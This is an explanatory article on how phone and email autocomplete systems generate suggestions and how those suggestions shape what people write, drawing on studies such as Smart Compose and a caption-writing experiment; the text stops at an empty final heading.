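# Predictive text and autocomplete as an unnoticed machine influence on human writing

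## What are predictive text and autocomplete, and how much writing passes through them?

Predictive text, or autocomplete, is software that guesses what a person is about to write and offers to insert it. Phone keyboards, email programs and word processors all have it. The writer accepts a suggested word or phrase with a tap or key press, or ignores it and keeps typing. The finished message goes out under the writer's name, and nothing in it shows which words the software supplied.

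Engineers designed the first such tools to save effort, and for most of the tools' history researchers judged them on speed and accuracy. Higgs, McCallum and colleagues (2021), in *RE-AIMing Predictive Text*, objected that companies had released predictive text to a vast public with little thought for how it affects communication. A tool that proposes words every second or so, while a person is still working out what to say, could change what they say, and they might well not notice.

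The guesses come from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. After "See you", a model might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.3, "soon" 0.2 and "there" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. To offer a phrase, the program adds a likely word to the text and predicts again. The probabilities reflect what tended to come next in the writing the model learned from, not what this writer means, but the two coincide often enough to make the tool useful.

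### The forms it takes

The most familiar form is the suggestion bar, the row above a phone keyboard that typically shows three predicted words. After someone types "See you", it might show "tomorrow", "soon" and "there". Each is a suggestion, text that the system offers and the writer may accept or ignore. If the writer taps "tomorrow", it becomes an accepted completion, suggested text that the writer inserts instead of typing it. The bar changes with every keystroke, so typing "l" next would probably bring up "later".

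Autocorrect changes words the writer has already typed. It turns "teh" into "the" when the writer presses the space bar, unless the writer acts to prevent it. Autocorrect and predictive text are closely related technically. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single component of Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, that corrects words, completes half-typed ones and predicts the next word.

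A smart reply is a short, complete answer to a message that the user can send with one tap. Stony Brook University's *Turning On/Off AI Features (Nudges, Smart Reply, Smart Compose) in Google Mail* gives "Thanks" and "Here it is" as typical examples from Gmail. Google's original version chose from a fairly small list of responses that people had vetted, and ran once per incoming message.

Inline completion is more open-ended. A predicted continuation appears at the cursor, often in grey. For example, a person who types "Thanks for your" might see "help with this". Google's version, Smart Compose, tries to extend every sentence as the user types it, taking account of context such as the subject line and the date (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). Gmail users accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Word users can press either Tab or the right arrow, according to Microsoft's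 *Editor text predictions in Word*.

The iPhone instead uses the space bar to accept an inline completion, according to Creative Techs' *Here’s How You Can Turn Off Inline Predictive Text Suggestions* (2024). People press the space bar after nearly every word, so a writer can accept a completion without deciding to. This may have happened to the iPhone owner who posted *How do I disable automatic text response in iPhone 17 Pro Max?* (2026) on Apple's support forum, complaining that the phone kept inserting replies the owner had erased. Another user blamed inline predictions, but nobody confirmed this, and one complaint proves little. Still, using a Tab key to accept completions would make this kind of confusion less likely.

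Large language models, which power chatbots, can continue a text for a sentence or more. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people using such a tool to write about whether social media is good for society. When a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, the tool suggested how to continue the passage. Suggestions of this length can contain a whole argument, rather than a single noun as in a suggestion bar.

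Completion differs from asking a chatbot for a draft, which Gmail also offers under the name "Help me write". In Google's example, the user asks for a quick status email to a colleague about a tour of national parks, and Gemini writes the whole message, pulling dates and budgets from the user's other emails. The user has requested the text and knows where it came from. Completions appear without a request, a few words at a time, in the middle of a sentence that is otherwise the writer's own. Someone who would never send an email written by a chatbot may accept completions all day without thinking of it as using AI.

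### Three routes of influence

Suggestions can get into a text by more than one route, and evidence about one of them settles little about the rest.

Predictive text most obviously affects writing when a writer accepts a suggestion, such as by tapping "tomorrow" to add it to a message. Suggestions can also affect which ideas a writer includes. For example, a writer might decline a suggestion about loneliness, then type a point about loneliness two sentences later. Bhat and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers who had seen suggestions on a topic were much more likely to cover that topic in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers accepted outright. An exposure effect is a change that comes from seeing suggestions, whether or not the writer accepts any.

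The third route is the writing process itself. A person using these tools can stop every few seconds to judge and elaborate on suggestions, instead of searching memory for their own ideas. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen. The interviewees felt in full control because they could always have edited the result, and they did not notice the tool's influence on them.

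How visible this influence is to the writer depends on the form it takes. The suggestion itself is in plain view, and a writer who accepts it generally knows at that moment that the word came from the machine. Afterwards, the word looks like any other in the sentence, and nothing reminds the writer where it came from. An idea picked up from a declined suggestion is harder to notice, because the writer typed the words themselves and has good reason to regard the idea as their own. To notice an effect on the writing process, the writer would need to know how the same text would have come out unaided, and they have no such version to compare.

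Readers are less able than writers to tell where suggestions influenced a text, because a typed "tomorrow" and a tapped "tomorrow" look identical and the reader never saw the screen. Anyone who later collects the text, whether to study how people write or to train another language model, has the same problem unless there is a writing log, a record of the keystrokes, the suggestions shown and the suggestions accepted. Ordinary emails and posts do not come with one. A good log identifies accepted text character by character. It helps trace borrowed ideas only if it also includes the suggestions the writer passed over. Even then, it can show that an idea such as loneliness appeared on the screen before it appeared in the essay, but not that the writer would not have thought of it alone. When suggestions change the writing process, no particular word reveals the change. Researchers can detect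 it by comparing many people who write with suggestions to many who write without them, but that comparison cannot establish whether any single text was affected.

### From typing aids to default settings

Word prediction started as an aid for people who found typing difficult. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) traces it to communication devices, particularly those for people with physical disabilities, for whom fewer keystrokes meant faster and easier conversation. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) gives a similar origin and adds poor typists to the intended users. The Reactive Keyboard of 1990 was an early aid of this kind. Early simulations by Koester and Levine, which Li and Feit review, showed that whether prediction helped even these users depended on how accurate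 it was, how the list was laid out and how long the user took to decide.

Touchscreens made typing harder, so word suggestions spread. Apple introduced them on the iPhone in 2014. Google then brought suggestions to email, first with Smart Reply and then, in 2018, with Smart Compose, which extended prediction from single words to phrases and from the phone to the desktop. Microsoft added text predictions to Word in 2021 and told customers they would be on by default, in a notice reproduced by the technology site Petri. By early 2024 Apple had added inline completions to the iPhone, iPad and Mac.

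In 2026 the standard iPhone and Android keyboards, Gmail, Outlook, Google Docs and Word all offer text suggestions. Whether these are on by default now depends on the product and, in Google's case, on the country.

Predictive text and autocomplete have long been standard on phones, and Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2020 that both Android and iOS, the iPhone's operating system, enabled suggestions by default. Apple now has separate switches for the suggestion bar and inline completions, which the how-to site AppleToolBox explains in a guide to disabling predictive text in iOS 26. The existence of such a guide suggests that many owners still find the feature already on.

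Google also turns writing suggestions on by default. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says that Gmail offers suggestions automatically, including some fitted to the user's own writing style. *Turn Smart Compose on or off for users* gives the same default for Docs and Slides, and for comments in Sheets and Drawings, in a limited number of languages. There is a large exception in Gmail, where Smart Compose works only if the user's "smart features" setting is on. Google leaves that setting off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so new users there get no completions until they turn it on.

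On July 1, 2025, Microsoft began turning text prediction off by default in the new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web, even for people who were using it (*Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook*, 2025). On phones, the change applied only to new users. In September 2026, Microsoft extended the policy to Word, classic Outlook and Outlook for Mac (*Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook*, Microsoft Insider blog). The announcement doesn't make clear whether existing installations will change or only new ones, as the trade publication Office Watch complained.

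Microsoft said it turned text predictions off by default in Word and Outlook to reduce unwanted interruptions. Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* adds that, according to the company, customer feedback showed that people generally prefer to type their own text. Microsoft gave no numbers, but it could see how customers used the feature, so its decision to make it opt-in for most of them is at least a hint that acceptance in office software was not high.

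### How much text the suggestions supply

Google, Apple and Microsoft publish no current acceptance rate for these products, and no estimate of the share of text that suggestions supply. Higgs and colleagues complained in 2021 that the industry held the usage data and that outsiders could not even establish what proportion of phone owners had the feature turned on. Little has changed since. Daly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested a new English model on people's phones, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the test. They measured typing speed and how often people modified the keyboard's suggestions, and reported that the new model did about as well as the old one, but they gave no acceptance rate.

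The only well-known figure is from 2019, when Chen and colleagues wrote that Smart Compose was saving Gmail's users over one billion characters of typing each week. They put the number of Gmail users at 1.5 billion, so the average saving was about two thirds of a character per person per week. People who used the feature must have saved far more, since many accounts send almost nothing and not everyone had access to it. But the figure doesn't show that the software was writing a large part of people's email.

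More recently, Google claimed over two billion "AI assists" a month across its office products, as McKay reported in *Google’s Latest Workspace Updates Push AI Deeper into Everyday Work*. This figure does not replace the earlier statistic, because it counts assists rather than the words people accepted, and it includes Sheets and the video-meeting program Meet.

There is some independent evidence for phones, but it is limited and dated. In *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage*, Li and Myers installed a tracking program on the Android phones of 17 people at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly students, for about two weeks in early 2016. The participants entered 476,322 characters. They typed 60.0% of them one at a time, pasted 2.7%, and entered the remaining 37.3% through auto-completion or a suggestion. Those 25,439 insertions averaged seven characters,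 or roughly a word and a space.

The tracker sorted every insertion into typing, pasting or auto-completion, so the auto-completed share of more than a third probably includes autocorrected words and words entered by sliding a finger across the keys, neither of which is a suggestion the writer chose. It also includes addresses that the phone filled in after someone typed the first letters of a contact's name. These addresses cannot account for the whole share, because instant messages and texts made up 81% of all the characters. Even if auto-completion had supplied every character outside those apps, it would still have supplied more than a fifth of the characters inside them.

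The phone data and the Gmail figure together also suggest that most accepted text is typed on phones. Li and Myers' participants each accepted about 5,000 auto-completed characters a week. The two numbers measure different things in very different groups of people, so the exact ratio means little, but differences in definition can't easily explain a gap of several thousandfold. If suggestions have a large effect on everyday writing through the volume of accepted text, that effect is most likely to be found in short personal messages typed on phones.

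People's use of suggestions varies widely around the average. Some typists rely on them to finish words, fix mistakes or add a capital letter or an apostrophe without looking for the key. Others, especially fast typists, largely ignore them, according to the research that Li and Feit survey. This is partly because picking a suggestion can take up to three times as long as pressing a key, since the eyes have to leave the keys, read the list and come back. If it takes three times as long, a person who has typed "tomo" saves a little time by tapping "tomorrow", but a person who has typed "tomorr" loses time because only two letters remain. Fast typists lose time more often because they can type the remaining letters so quickly.

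People also use suggestions for reasons besides speed. In earlier experiments, people typed faster without suggestions but still liked having them, and people often report that suggestions make writing feel like less work. Some check a word's spelling in the suggestion bar before typing it themselves.

Acceptance rates, including any that the companies might one day release, don't measure how often people look at suggestions without using them. Eye-tracking work that Li and Feit cite shows that people who use suggestions check the list far more often than they pick from it, and that they sometimes type out a word in full while the same word is on the list. A writer who accepts very few suggestions may therefore still have read many of them.

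## How does a system choose the words it suggests?

A language model supplies probabilities, which the software uses to choose the few words it shows. A phone keyboard first has to work out what the writer has typed.

### From taps to words on a phone

A fingertip is wider than a key on a phone screen, so people often hit the wrong key. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that typists get 8 or 9 percent of letters wrong without software correction. If those errors fell at random, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one.

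Gboard treats each tap as evidence about which key the writer meant. Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues (2017) described an early version of its decoder, the part that turns taps into words, in *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers*. The decoder centres a bell curve on each key, so a tap near the border between R and T counts partly towards both letters. Each candidate word gets a spatial score for how well it fits the taps and a language model score for how well it follows the words before it. The decoder picks the word with the best combined score, as Sivek and Riley (2022) explain in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*.

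Suppose someone types "you're fa" and then taps near the border between R and T. The taps might fit "far" with a probability of 0.6 and "fat" with 0.4, while the language model gives "far" 0.01 and "fat" 0.03. Multiplying these gives 0.006 for "far" and 0.012 for "fat", so "fat" comes first even though the finger landed closer to R. Ouyang and colleagues used this pair of words to show how badly a correction can go wrong, and their decoder penalizes changes to words that are already valid. According to *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024), a strong enough language-model score can replace even a letter that the finger hit accurately.

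Daly and colleagues explain that Gboard's current decoder uses a language model twice. In the first pass, it generates candidates by following many possible spellings at once as the taps arrive, allowing for neighbouring keys, missed letters and extra ones. It drops any spelling whose combined score falls too far behind. In the second pass, it re-ranks the remaining candidates with a language model.

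The first pass has to be quick, because a key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested used a small neural network with 6.4 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). When the writer starts a new word, the network assigns a probability to each of the 30,000 words in its vocabulary. The decoder ignores probabilities below about three in ten million, which usually leaves between 1,000 and 5,000 words. For the rest of the keyboard's 170,000-word dictionary, it relies on how common each word is in general, with little help from the context, so a rare word starts at a disadvantage even if it fits the sentence perfectly.

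The keyboard then shows the top candidates in the suggestion bar, and autocorrect replaces the typed letters if the best candidate outscores them by a large enough margin. The decoder Ouyang and colleagues built could also change an earlier word based on a later one. For example, "food" is a reasonable way to start a sentence, but "good" becomes much more likely once "luck" follows.

As someone types a word, the keyboard's suggestions depend more on the taps and less on the language model. Once someone has typed "tomor", almost nothing but "tomorrow" fits, so the suggestion mostly saves effort. After "See you" and a space, there are no taps to interpret, so the next-word suggestions depend on the language model alone. The keyboard can most influence what someone writes at this point, because the writer may not have decided on a word yet.

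### From word counts to neural networks

Early keyboards used n-gram models, which are tables of how often short sequences of words occur. To predict what follows "see you", such a model looks up how often "see you tomorrow" and "see you soon" appeared in its training text. The lookup is fast, but the model uses only the last few words. Given "My flight has been cancelled, so I won't see you", a model limited to three words of context predicts the next word from "won't see you" alone. If a sequence never appeared in the training text, the model has to fall back on a shorter one.

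*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes how SwiftKey, Microsoft's phone keyboard, moved from n-grams to a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of the sentence. Microsoft then developed a small transformer, a network that can draw directly on every earlier word. Chatbots use the same design at a much larger scale. SwiftKey's version takes up about 6 megabytes and has a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Microsoft trained it on web pages and Twitter posts, then on text typed by millions of SwiftKey users. Apple announced a transformer for its own keyboard in 2023, and an outside programmer who tried to reverse-engineer it estimated that it has about 34 million parameters.

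The finished transformer predicted the next word modestly better than the recurrent network then in use, scoring 17.3 against 16.2 on short samples of real typing. A recurrent network with the same 20,000-word vocabulary as the transformer also scored 17.3, so most of the gain seems to have come from doubling the vocabulary. In a live test, users of the two keyboards edited their text at nearly the same rate. Abouelenin and colleagues attribute this to a separate personal model, which learns each user's words and soon outweighs the general model.

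Gboard's switch from n-grams to a neural network in the first pass also brought small gains. Across five varieties of English, Spanish and Portuguese, the proportion of words that people had to modify fell by 0.26 to 1.19 percent of its previous level. These tests measure whether the keyboard got in people's way. Neither company reported whether the new model changed what people wrote. An edit rate can't show this, because a writer who accepts an unplanned word and leaves it alone counts as a success.

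### One Smart Compose request in 2019

Keystrokes on a computer are usually reliable, so an email program there can be designed mainly to predict phrases. The most detailed public account of such a program is the 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues on Gmail's Smart Compose, though Google may have changed any part of the system since then.

Gmail sends a request to Google's servers with each new keystroke. The request includes the typed text, the subject line, the previous message, the date and time, and the user's region. The date helps the system offer "Happy Thanksgiving" in the right month, and the region determines whether it offers "behavior" or "behaviour". The previous message also affects the suggestion. When a reply to "Do you want tea?" began with the letter Y, the system suggested "Yes please". When the previous message was "Thank you!", the same letter produced "You're welcome".

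The model represents each word as a list of numbers. To process the subject line and the previous message quickly, it averages the lists for the words in each, which preserves the general topic but loses the word order. Wu (2018) explained in *Smart Compose*, a post on Google's research blog, that a model which processed the context more fully made good predictions but exceeded the time limit by orders of magnitude.

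Next the model encodes the prefix, meaning the text typed so far. It reads the completed words in order and keeps a running summary. The server saves that summary between requests, so it usually processes only what the writer has added since the last request.

The system then looks for a continuation using beam search, which builds several phrases at once. At each step it extends every phrase it has kept by one word, ranks the results and keeps only the top few. Suppose that after "Thanks" the model gives "for" a probability of 0.5 and "so" 0.4. Always taking the most likely word would select "for". But if the most likely word after "for" is "the", at 0.3, then "for the" has a probability of only 0.15. If "much" follows "so" with a probability of 0.9, "so much" has a probability of 0.36. A beam search that keeps both "for" and "so" finds this more probable phrase. A phrase is complete when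 it reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length. If the writer has stopped in the middle of a word, the first step considers only words that begin with the letters already typed.

Multiplying probabilities makes every long phrase look unlikely, because each extra word lowers the total. Smart Compose corrected for this by averaging. It took the logarithm of each word's probability and divided the sum by the number of words:

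score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A word with a probability of 1 contributes 0 and a less likely word contributes a negative number, so scores closer to 0 are better. In these invented examples, the words "to seeing you" might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 after "Looking forward", which give a score of about -0.14. The words "on Thursday morning" might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 after "We could meet", which give a score of about -0.74.

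The system showed its best phrase only if the score passed a confidence threshold. With a threshold of -0.3, the writer would see "to seeing you" but not "on Thursday morning". The model can predict with high confidence that some day will follow "on", but only the writer knows which day suits them. The threshold therefore favors stock phrases over the details that carry a sentence's information.

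Because the score averages predictability over the words in a phrase, it can also favour a long stock phrase over a short suggestion that is more likely to be right. A single word with a probability of 0.7 scores about -0.36 and stays hidden, while "to seeing you" appears, although the chance that all three of its words are right is only 0.65.

Google's engineers set the threshold according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear. A lower threshold produces more suggestions, but also more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compared suggestions that passed the threshold with what people had written. For one of the smaller models, about 85 percent of one-word suggestions matched, compared with 52 percent of two-word suggestions and 32 percent of five-word suggestions. Accepting a five-word suggestion would therefore have changed the text about two thirds of the time, though often only from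 one polite formula to another.

The whole process had to finish within 60 milliseconds for at least 90 percent of requests. That limit ruled out the team's best models, so Google chose a recurrent network. The largest transformer in one comparison took about four times as long per suggestion as a small recurrent network and matched people's actual words only slightly more often, 67.7 percent of the time against 67.0.

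Smart Compose now works in five languages, but Google's current help page does not name the model behind it. In January 2026, Google replaced Gmail's smart replies with Suggested Replies, which draw on the conversation and the user's style. Google said in its announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, that Gemini 3 made many of that month's new features possible, but it did not explain how the system scores candidate replies or when it withholds one.

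### Fitting suggestions to the writer

A single model for everyone misses personal habits, so Smart Compose added a small n-gram model for each user, trained on the emails that person had sent in the past few months. At every step of the beam search, the system blended its probabilities with those of the global model:

P = aP(personal) + (1 - a)P(global)

The weight a sets how much the personal model counts. In Google's tests, suggestions matched people's writing best when a was 0.4. At that weight, if the personal model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the global model gives it 0.05, the blended probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.23, which is more than four times the global model's figure.

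In Chen and colleagues' example from a test account, the global model completed "Will this work for sm" with "small group?", while the blended model offered "smartcompose?", a word this user often wrote. When Google launched personalisation, people accepted suggestions about 6 percent more often in relative terms.

The blend still favours other people's wording. Suppose a writer always uses a certain word in a certain place and nobody else does. The personal model gives it a probability of 1 and the global model gives it 0, so with a weight of 0.4 on the personal model, its blended probability is 0.4. A word that the writer never uses there, but to which the global model gives 0.9, has a blended probability of 0.54 and ranks higher. Giving the personal model enough weight would reverse this order, but a personal model built from a few months of email makes poor predictions about anything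 the writer has not said before, and accuracy fell when Google raised the weight beyond 0.4.

Phone keyboards personalise too. Gboard can learn word sequences and contacts' names from a user, and Sivek and Riley worked on adapting the assumed centres of the keys to where each person's fingers land. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reports Apple's June 2026 announcement that smart replies in iOS 27 would draw on the user's writing style and that its composition assistant would adapt to how the user writes to each contact. Apple's approach could in principle distinguish a person's messages to a manager from those to a sister, which the single personal model in the 2019 system did not do.

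### Why common wording wins

These systems favour common wording because they choose the most probable text, whether or not anyone at Google or Microsoft wants people to write alike. Suppose 80 percent of writers follow some opening with "soon", the rest use a dozen other words, and the training text reflects this split. An inline completion that shows only the top candidate will offer "soon" to everyone, including the 20 percent who would have written something else.

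People don't usually write the most probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found human writing to be, on average, much less probable per word or piece of a word than text a language model produced by beam search. People kept moving from predictable words to less likely ones that carried more information. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a basic feature of communication, because people avoid stating the obvious. A system that searches for the likeliest continuation therefore looks for text that people tend not to produce for long.

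Beam search strengthens the effect for set phrases. In the earlier example, "so much" ranked above "for the" because "so" almost determined the next word, and set phrases contain many words like "so". The threshold then removes the candidates that are hardest to predict, which also affects what the suggestions can contain.

Limits on vocabulary and privacy protections also favour common wording. Smart Compose knew only the 50,000 most frequent English words, and Google replaced rarer words and people's names with placeholders before training. Wu reported extensive tests to ensure that the model memorised only common phrases that several users had written. Gboard and SwiftKey now rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can alter the trained model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) announced in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential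 Privacy* that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had such a guarantee. These protections are good because they help keep private details, such as addresses, out of strangers' suggestions, but they also limit how much a model can learn from one person's turns of phrase. If a company later retrains on text that contains accepted suggestions, common phrases may become even more common.

Users want some of this. An email has a greeting, a few stock courtesies and a request, and there is little merit in typing the courtesies by hand. The search procedure is well suited to those parts, but it cannot distinguish a courtesy the writer would have typed anyway from a probable phrase that replaces something more specific.

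### Where designers intervene

Designers adjust the output of these systems, mostly by removing words. Ouyang and colleagues describe a hand-checked vocabulary that keeps misspellings such as "gogle" out of the suggestions, however often they occur in the training text. SwiftKey's developers filter profanity from the training data. Smart Compose could drop offensive words during the beam search, before they became part of a candidate phrase. By 2018 Google had also barred its predictive tools from mentioning tragic events or the company's business rivals, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters story carried by Global News. The ban on rivals shows that companies can filter suggestions to serve their own interests as well as to protect users from offence.

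The best-documented case concerns gender. In January 2018 a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Chen and colleagues report that the same sentence with "a nurse" led to a suggestion with "her". The model had learned this pattern from email in which "him" more often followed "investor" and "her" more often followed "nurse", not from a rule anyone had written. Because the system searched for the most likely phrase, it turned that difference in frequency into a definite guess about one person's gender.

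The Smart Compose team, about 15 engineers and designers, tried several workarounds and found none that was both free of bias and worth using, so it blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Product manager Paul Lambert told Reuters that the ban affected fewer than 1 percent of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. At the time, Smart Compose assisted with 11 percent of messages sent from Gmail's website. Google applied the same ban to smart replies.

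Blocking pronouns is easy and reliably prevents that mistake, but the model's associations remain and can show up in words the filter doesn't cover. Reuters noted that Google's and Apple's phone keyboards still offered "policeman" to complete "police" and "salesman" to complete "sales". Developers who rely on a list of banned words also have to anticipate each problem in each language, and Google employed people outside the United States to look for local problems.

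### Models trained to follow instructions

Typing tools are starting to use larger models. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted Gemini Nano, a model with billions of parameters, to correct badly mistyped text on phones by rewriting a passage using the surrounding context. The Gboard models that Daly and colleagues trained in 2026 had at most 10 million parameters.

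Large language models differ from keyboard models in training as well as size. Both start by learning to continue ordinary text, but developers then train the large language model to be a useful assistant. They have it imitate example answers, and then typically make it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer. The probability it assigns to a word then reflects the developers' examples and the raters' preferences, as well as how likely people are to write that word.

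This later training can itself make writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of open models write very short stories at each stage of their training, 20 for each of ten prompts. They measured how surprising the stories were using a model from the other family that had not been trained for chat. Compared with the original model's stories, those from later stages were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per word or piece of a word in the OLMo-2 family, and 24 to 25 percent less in the Zephyr family. Earlier research they cite attributes some of this narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, but in their own results nearly all of the drop came at the earlier step, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Short stories by fairly small models differ greatly from email completions, so the percentages may not carry over.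 The direction of the change still suggests that a completion tool built on such a model could favour common wording even before it searches for the likeliest phrase.

A company can also steer a large language model through a hidden prompt, a set of instructions placed before the writer's text. The model predicts the next words from both. If a writer types "Your report was", a model with no instructions might give "late" a fairly high probability. An instruction to keep messages warm and professional would shift some of that probability to "excellent". The writer sees the suggested word but not the instruction that made it more likely. A pronoun filter can only remove suggestions, while a hidden prompt can change their tone, their subject or the side they take in an argument. The company can rewrite the prompt at any time without training a new model.

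## Do suggestions make writing shorter and more predictable?

Keyboards offer everyone the likeliest wording, but this changes what people write only if they accept words they weren't already about to type. Otherwise, suggestions just save some taps. Researchers can test this only by letting people choose their own words, yet for a long time most keyboard studies gave people phrases to copy. In Quinn and Zhai's *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), for example, people copied text with suggestions always present, never present, or present only above a probability threshold. Such an experiment can measure how much suggestions speed up or slow down typing, but not whether they change what people write, because everyone has to type the assigned words.

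In 2020, Arnold and colleagues used the same three conditions but let people write freely. Earlier experiments on free writing had compared one kind of suggestion with another, but this one also had people write with no suggestions.

### The caption experiment

The researchers recruited people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The 109 people whose data they kept each captioned 12 photographs on their own touchscreen devices, for a total of 1,308 captions. Most of the photographs showed outdoor activities or familiar scenes, such as a train station. The researchers asked for specific and accurate captions and paid a 50-cent bonus for the best ones.

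Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always above the keyboard, four with no suggestions, and four with a keyboard that hid all three words unless the model's confidence passed a threshold. The threshold was set so that suggestions would appear at the start of about half the words. Because everyone wrote under all three conditions, a naturally terse writer lowered all three averages alike.

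The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. If someone has typed "a man riding a" and the top three suggestions are "wave", "horse" and "skateboard", then "wave" counts as predictable. "Longboard" does not, even if the system would have suggested it once the writer had typed "lon".

The researchers could apply this test even to captions that people typed with no suggestion bar, because it only requires running the model over the finished text and checking whether each word was among its top three guesses. Counting accepted suggestions would not have worked for this comparison, since the count is always zero when no suggestions are shown. The researchers also corrected typos before scoring, because misspelled words would have counted as unpredictable and people made most of their typos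 when they had no suggestions.

| Average per caption | Never shown | Always shown | Shown only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words | 7.93 | 8.31 | 7.53 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.69 | 5.55 | 5.83 |
| Total words | 14.62 | 13.86 | 13.36 |
| Share predictable | 55% | 61% | 57% |

Captions were more predictable when suggestions were always on than when they were off, mainly because people used fewer words that the model did not predict. They used 1.14 fewer of these words per caption (95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60), a drop of about a sixth. The number of predictable words rose by only 0.38, with an interval that just includes zero. Captions also became about 5 percent shorter, losing 0.76 words (0.18 to 1.36).

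People wrote shorter captions with suggestions, although Arnold and colleagues had wondered whether suggestions would lead to longer texts by making each word easier to enter. Simple laziness doesn't explain the result, because people without suggestions wrote the longest captions even though they had to type every letter and would have saved the most effort by keeping them short.

### How one tap removes a detail

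One of the photographs shows a baseball player swinging a bat. A writer who has typed "a" may be about to write "hitter" or "baseball player", but the keyboard suggests "man", which is accurate and takes one tap. If the writer accepts it, the caption omits what the man does, and nothing about the sentence looks wrong.

*Predictive text systems change what we write*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, gives two captions for this photograph. Someone who saw suggestions wrote "a man is swinging his bat at a baseball game". Someone who saw none described a "baseball player wearing number eight" and mentioned the people watching from the dugout. Different people wrote the captions, so they illustrate the effect but don't prove it. The first caption also shows that a writer can restore some of the lost information later in the sentence.

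Arnold's lecture slides, *Predictive Text Biases Writers*, call this kind of replacement a substitution nudge and distinguish it from a skip-nudge, in which the keyboard offers a word too early. For example, someone who has typed "on a" may intend to continue with "green tennis court". If the keyboard suggests "tennis" and the writer taps it, they skip "green".

The 2020 paper attributes the shorter captions to skipping, on the assumption that substitution swaps one word for another and leaves the length unchanged. But in the paper's own baseball example, "man" can replace the two words "baseball player", so substitution could also shorten a text.

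Researchers can't observe skipped words directly, so Arnold and colleagues took the 436 captions that people had typed without suggestions and looked for places where the keyboard would have offered the word after next. They found at least one such place in 69 percent of the captions. The words that writers might have skipped included "red", "white" and "small". Captions written with suggestions always on contained an average of 0.30 fewer adjectives (0.15 to 0.45) and 0.14 fewer colour words (0.03 to 0.26). The team thought of these checks after seeing the data and described them as exploratory.

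### Hiding the weaker guesses

In the caption experiment, a confidence threshold like Smart Compose's only partly protected people's own wording. People used 0.78 fewer predictable words when the keyboard hid its less confident suggestions than when it always showed suggestions, which suggests they made fewer substitutions. But captions written with the threshold still had 0.86 fewer unpredictable words than unaided captions (0.46 to 1.27). They were also the shortest of all, averaging 1.26 fewer words than unaided captions (0.66 to 1.86).

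This does not fit the skipping explanation well. The threshold would have removed more than half of the opportunities to skip a word, leaving 228 of 488. If skipping were the main cause of short captions, captions written with only confident suggestions should have been longer than those written with suggestions always on. They were half a word shorter, although that difference could be due to chance. One possible reason, which the researchers raised before giving their results, is that a suggestion appearing suddenly in an empty bar attracts more attention than one in a bar that is always full. Showing fewer suggestions might then make each one more influential.

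### Speed, effort and errors

Participants liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times, the one that showed only high-confidence suggestions 101 times and the plain one 20 times. Many therefore thought suggestions helped them be specific, or at least did not notice a loss. They also rated writing without suggestions as about one point more demanding, physically and mentally, on a seven-point scale. They left typos in 73 of the 436 captions they wrote without suggestions, compared with 24 of the 436 they wrote with suggestions always on.

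Suggestions made slow typists faster. Arnold and colleagues divided each person's speed with suggestions by the same person's speed without them, then fitted a straight line:

speed ratio = b + a × unaided speed

Unaided speed is in characters per second. The confidence intervals were 1.35 to 1.66 for b and -0.29 to -0.14 for a. As a rough estimate, the midpoints imply that someone who types one character per second unaided would become about 29 percent faster, and that the benefit would disappear at about 2.3 characters per second, or 28 words per minute. Some of the fastest typists did slow down, but the experiment included too few of them to be conclusive.

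Other experiments found no gain in speed. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (2020), which had 170 participants, word prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but took about two seconds longer than typing the word. Suggestions had some advantages on the caption keyboard, whose model was trained on captions and so predicted words well. That keyboard also had no autocorrect, so tapping a suggestion helped writers avoid typos they could fix only by backspacing. Suggestions probably save less time on an ordinary phone, where autocorrect already corrects fast, careless typing.

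### How far the caption result carries

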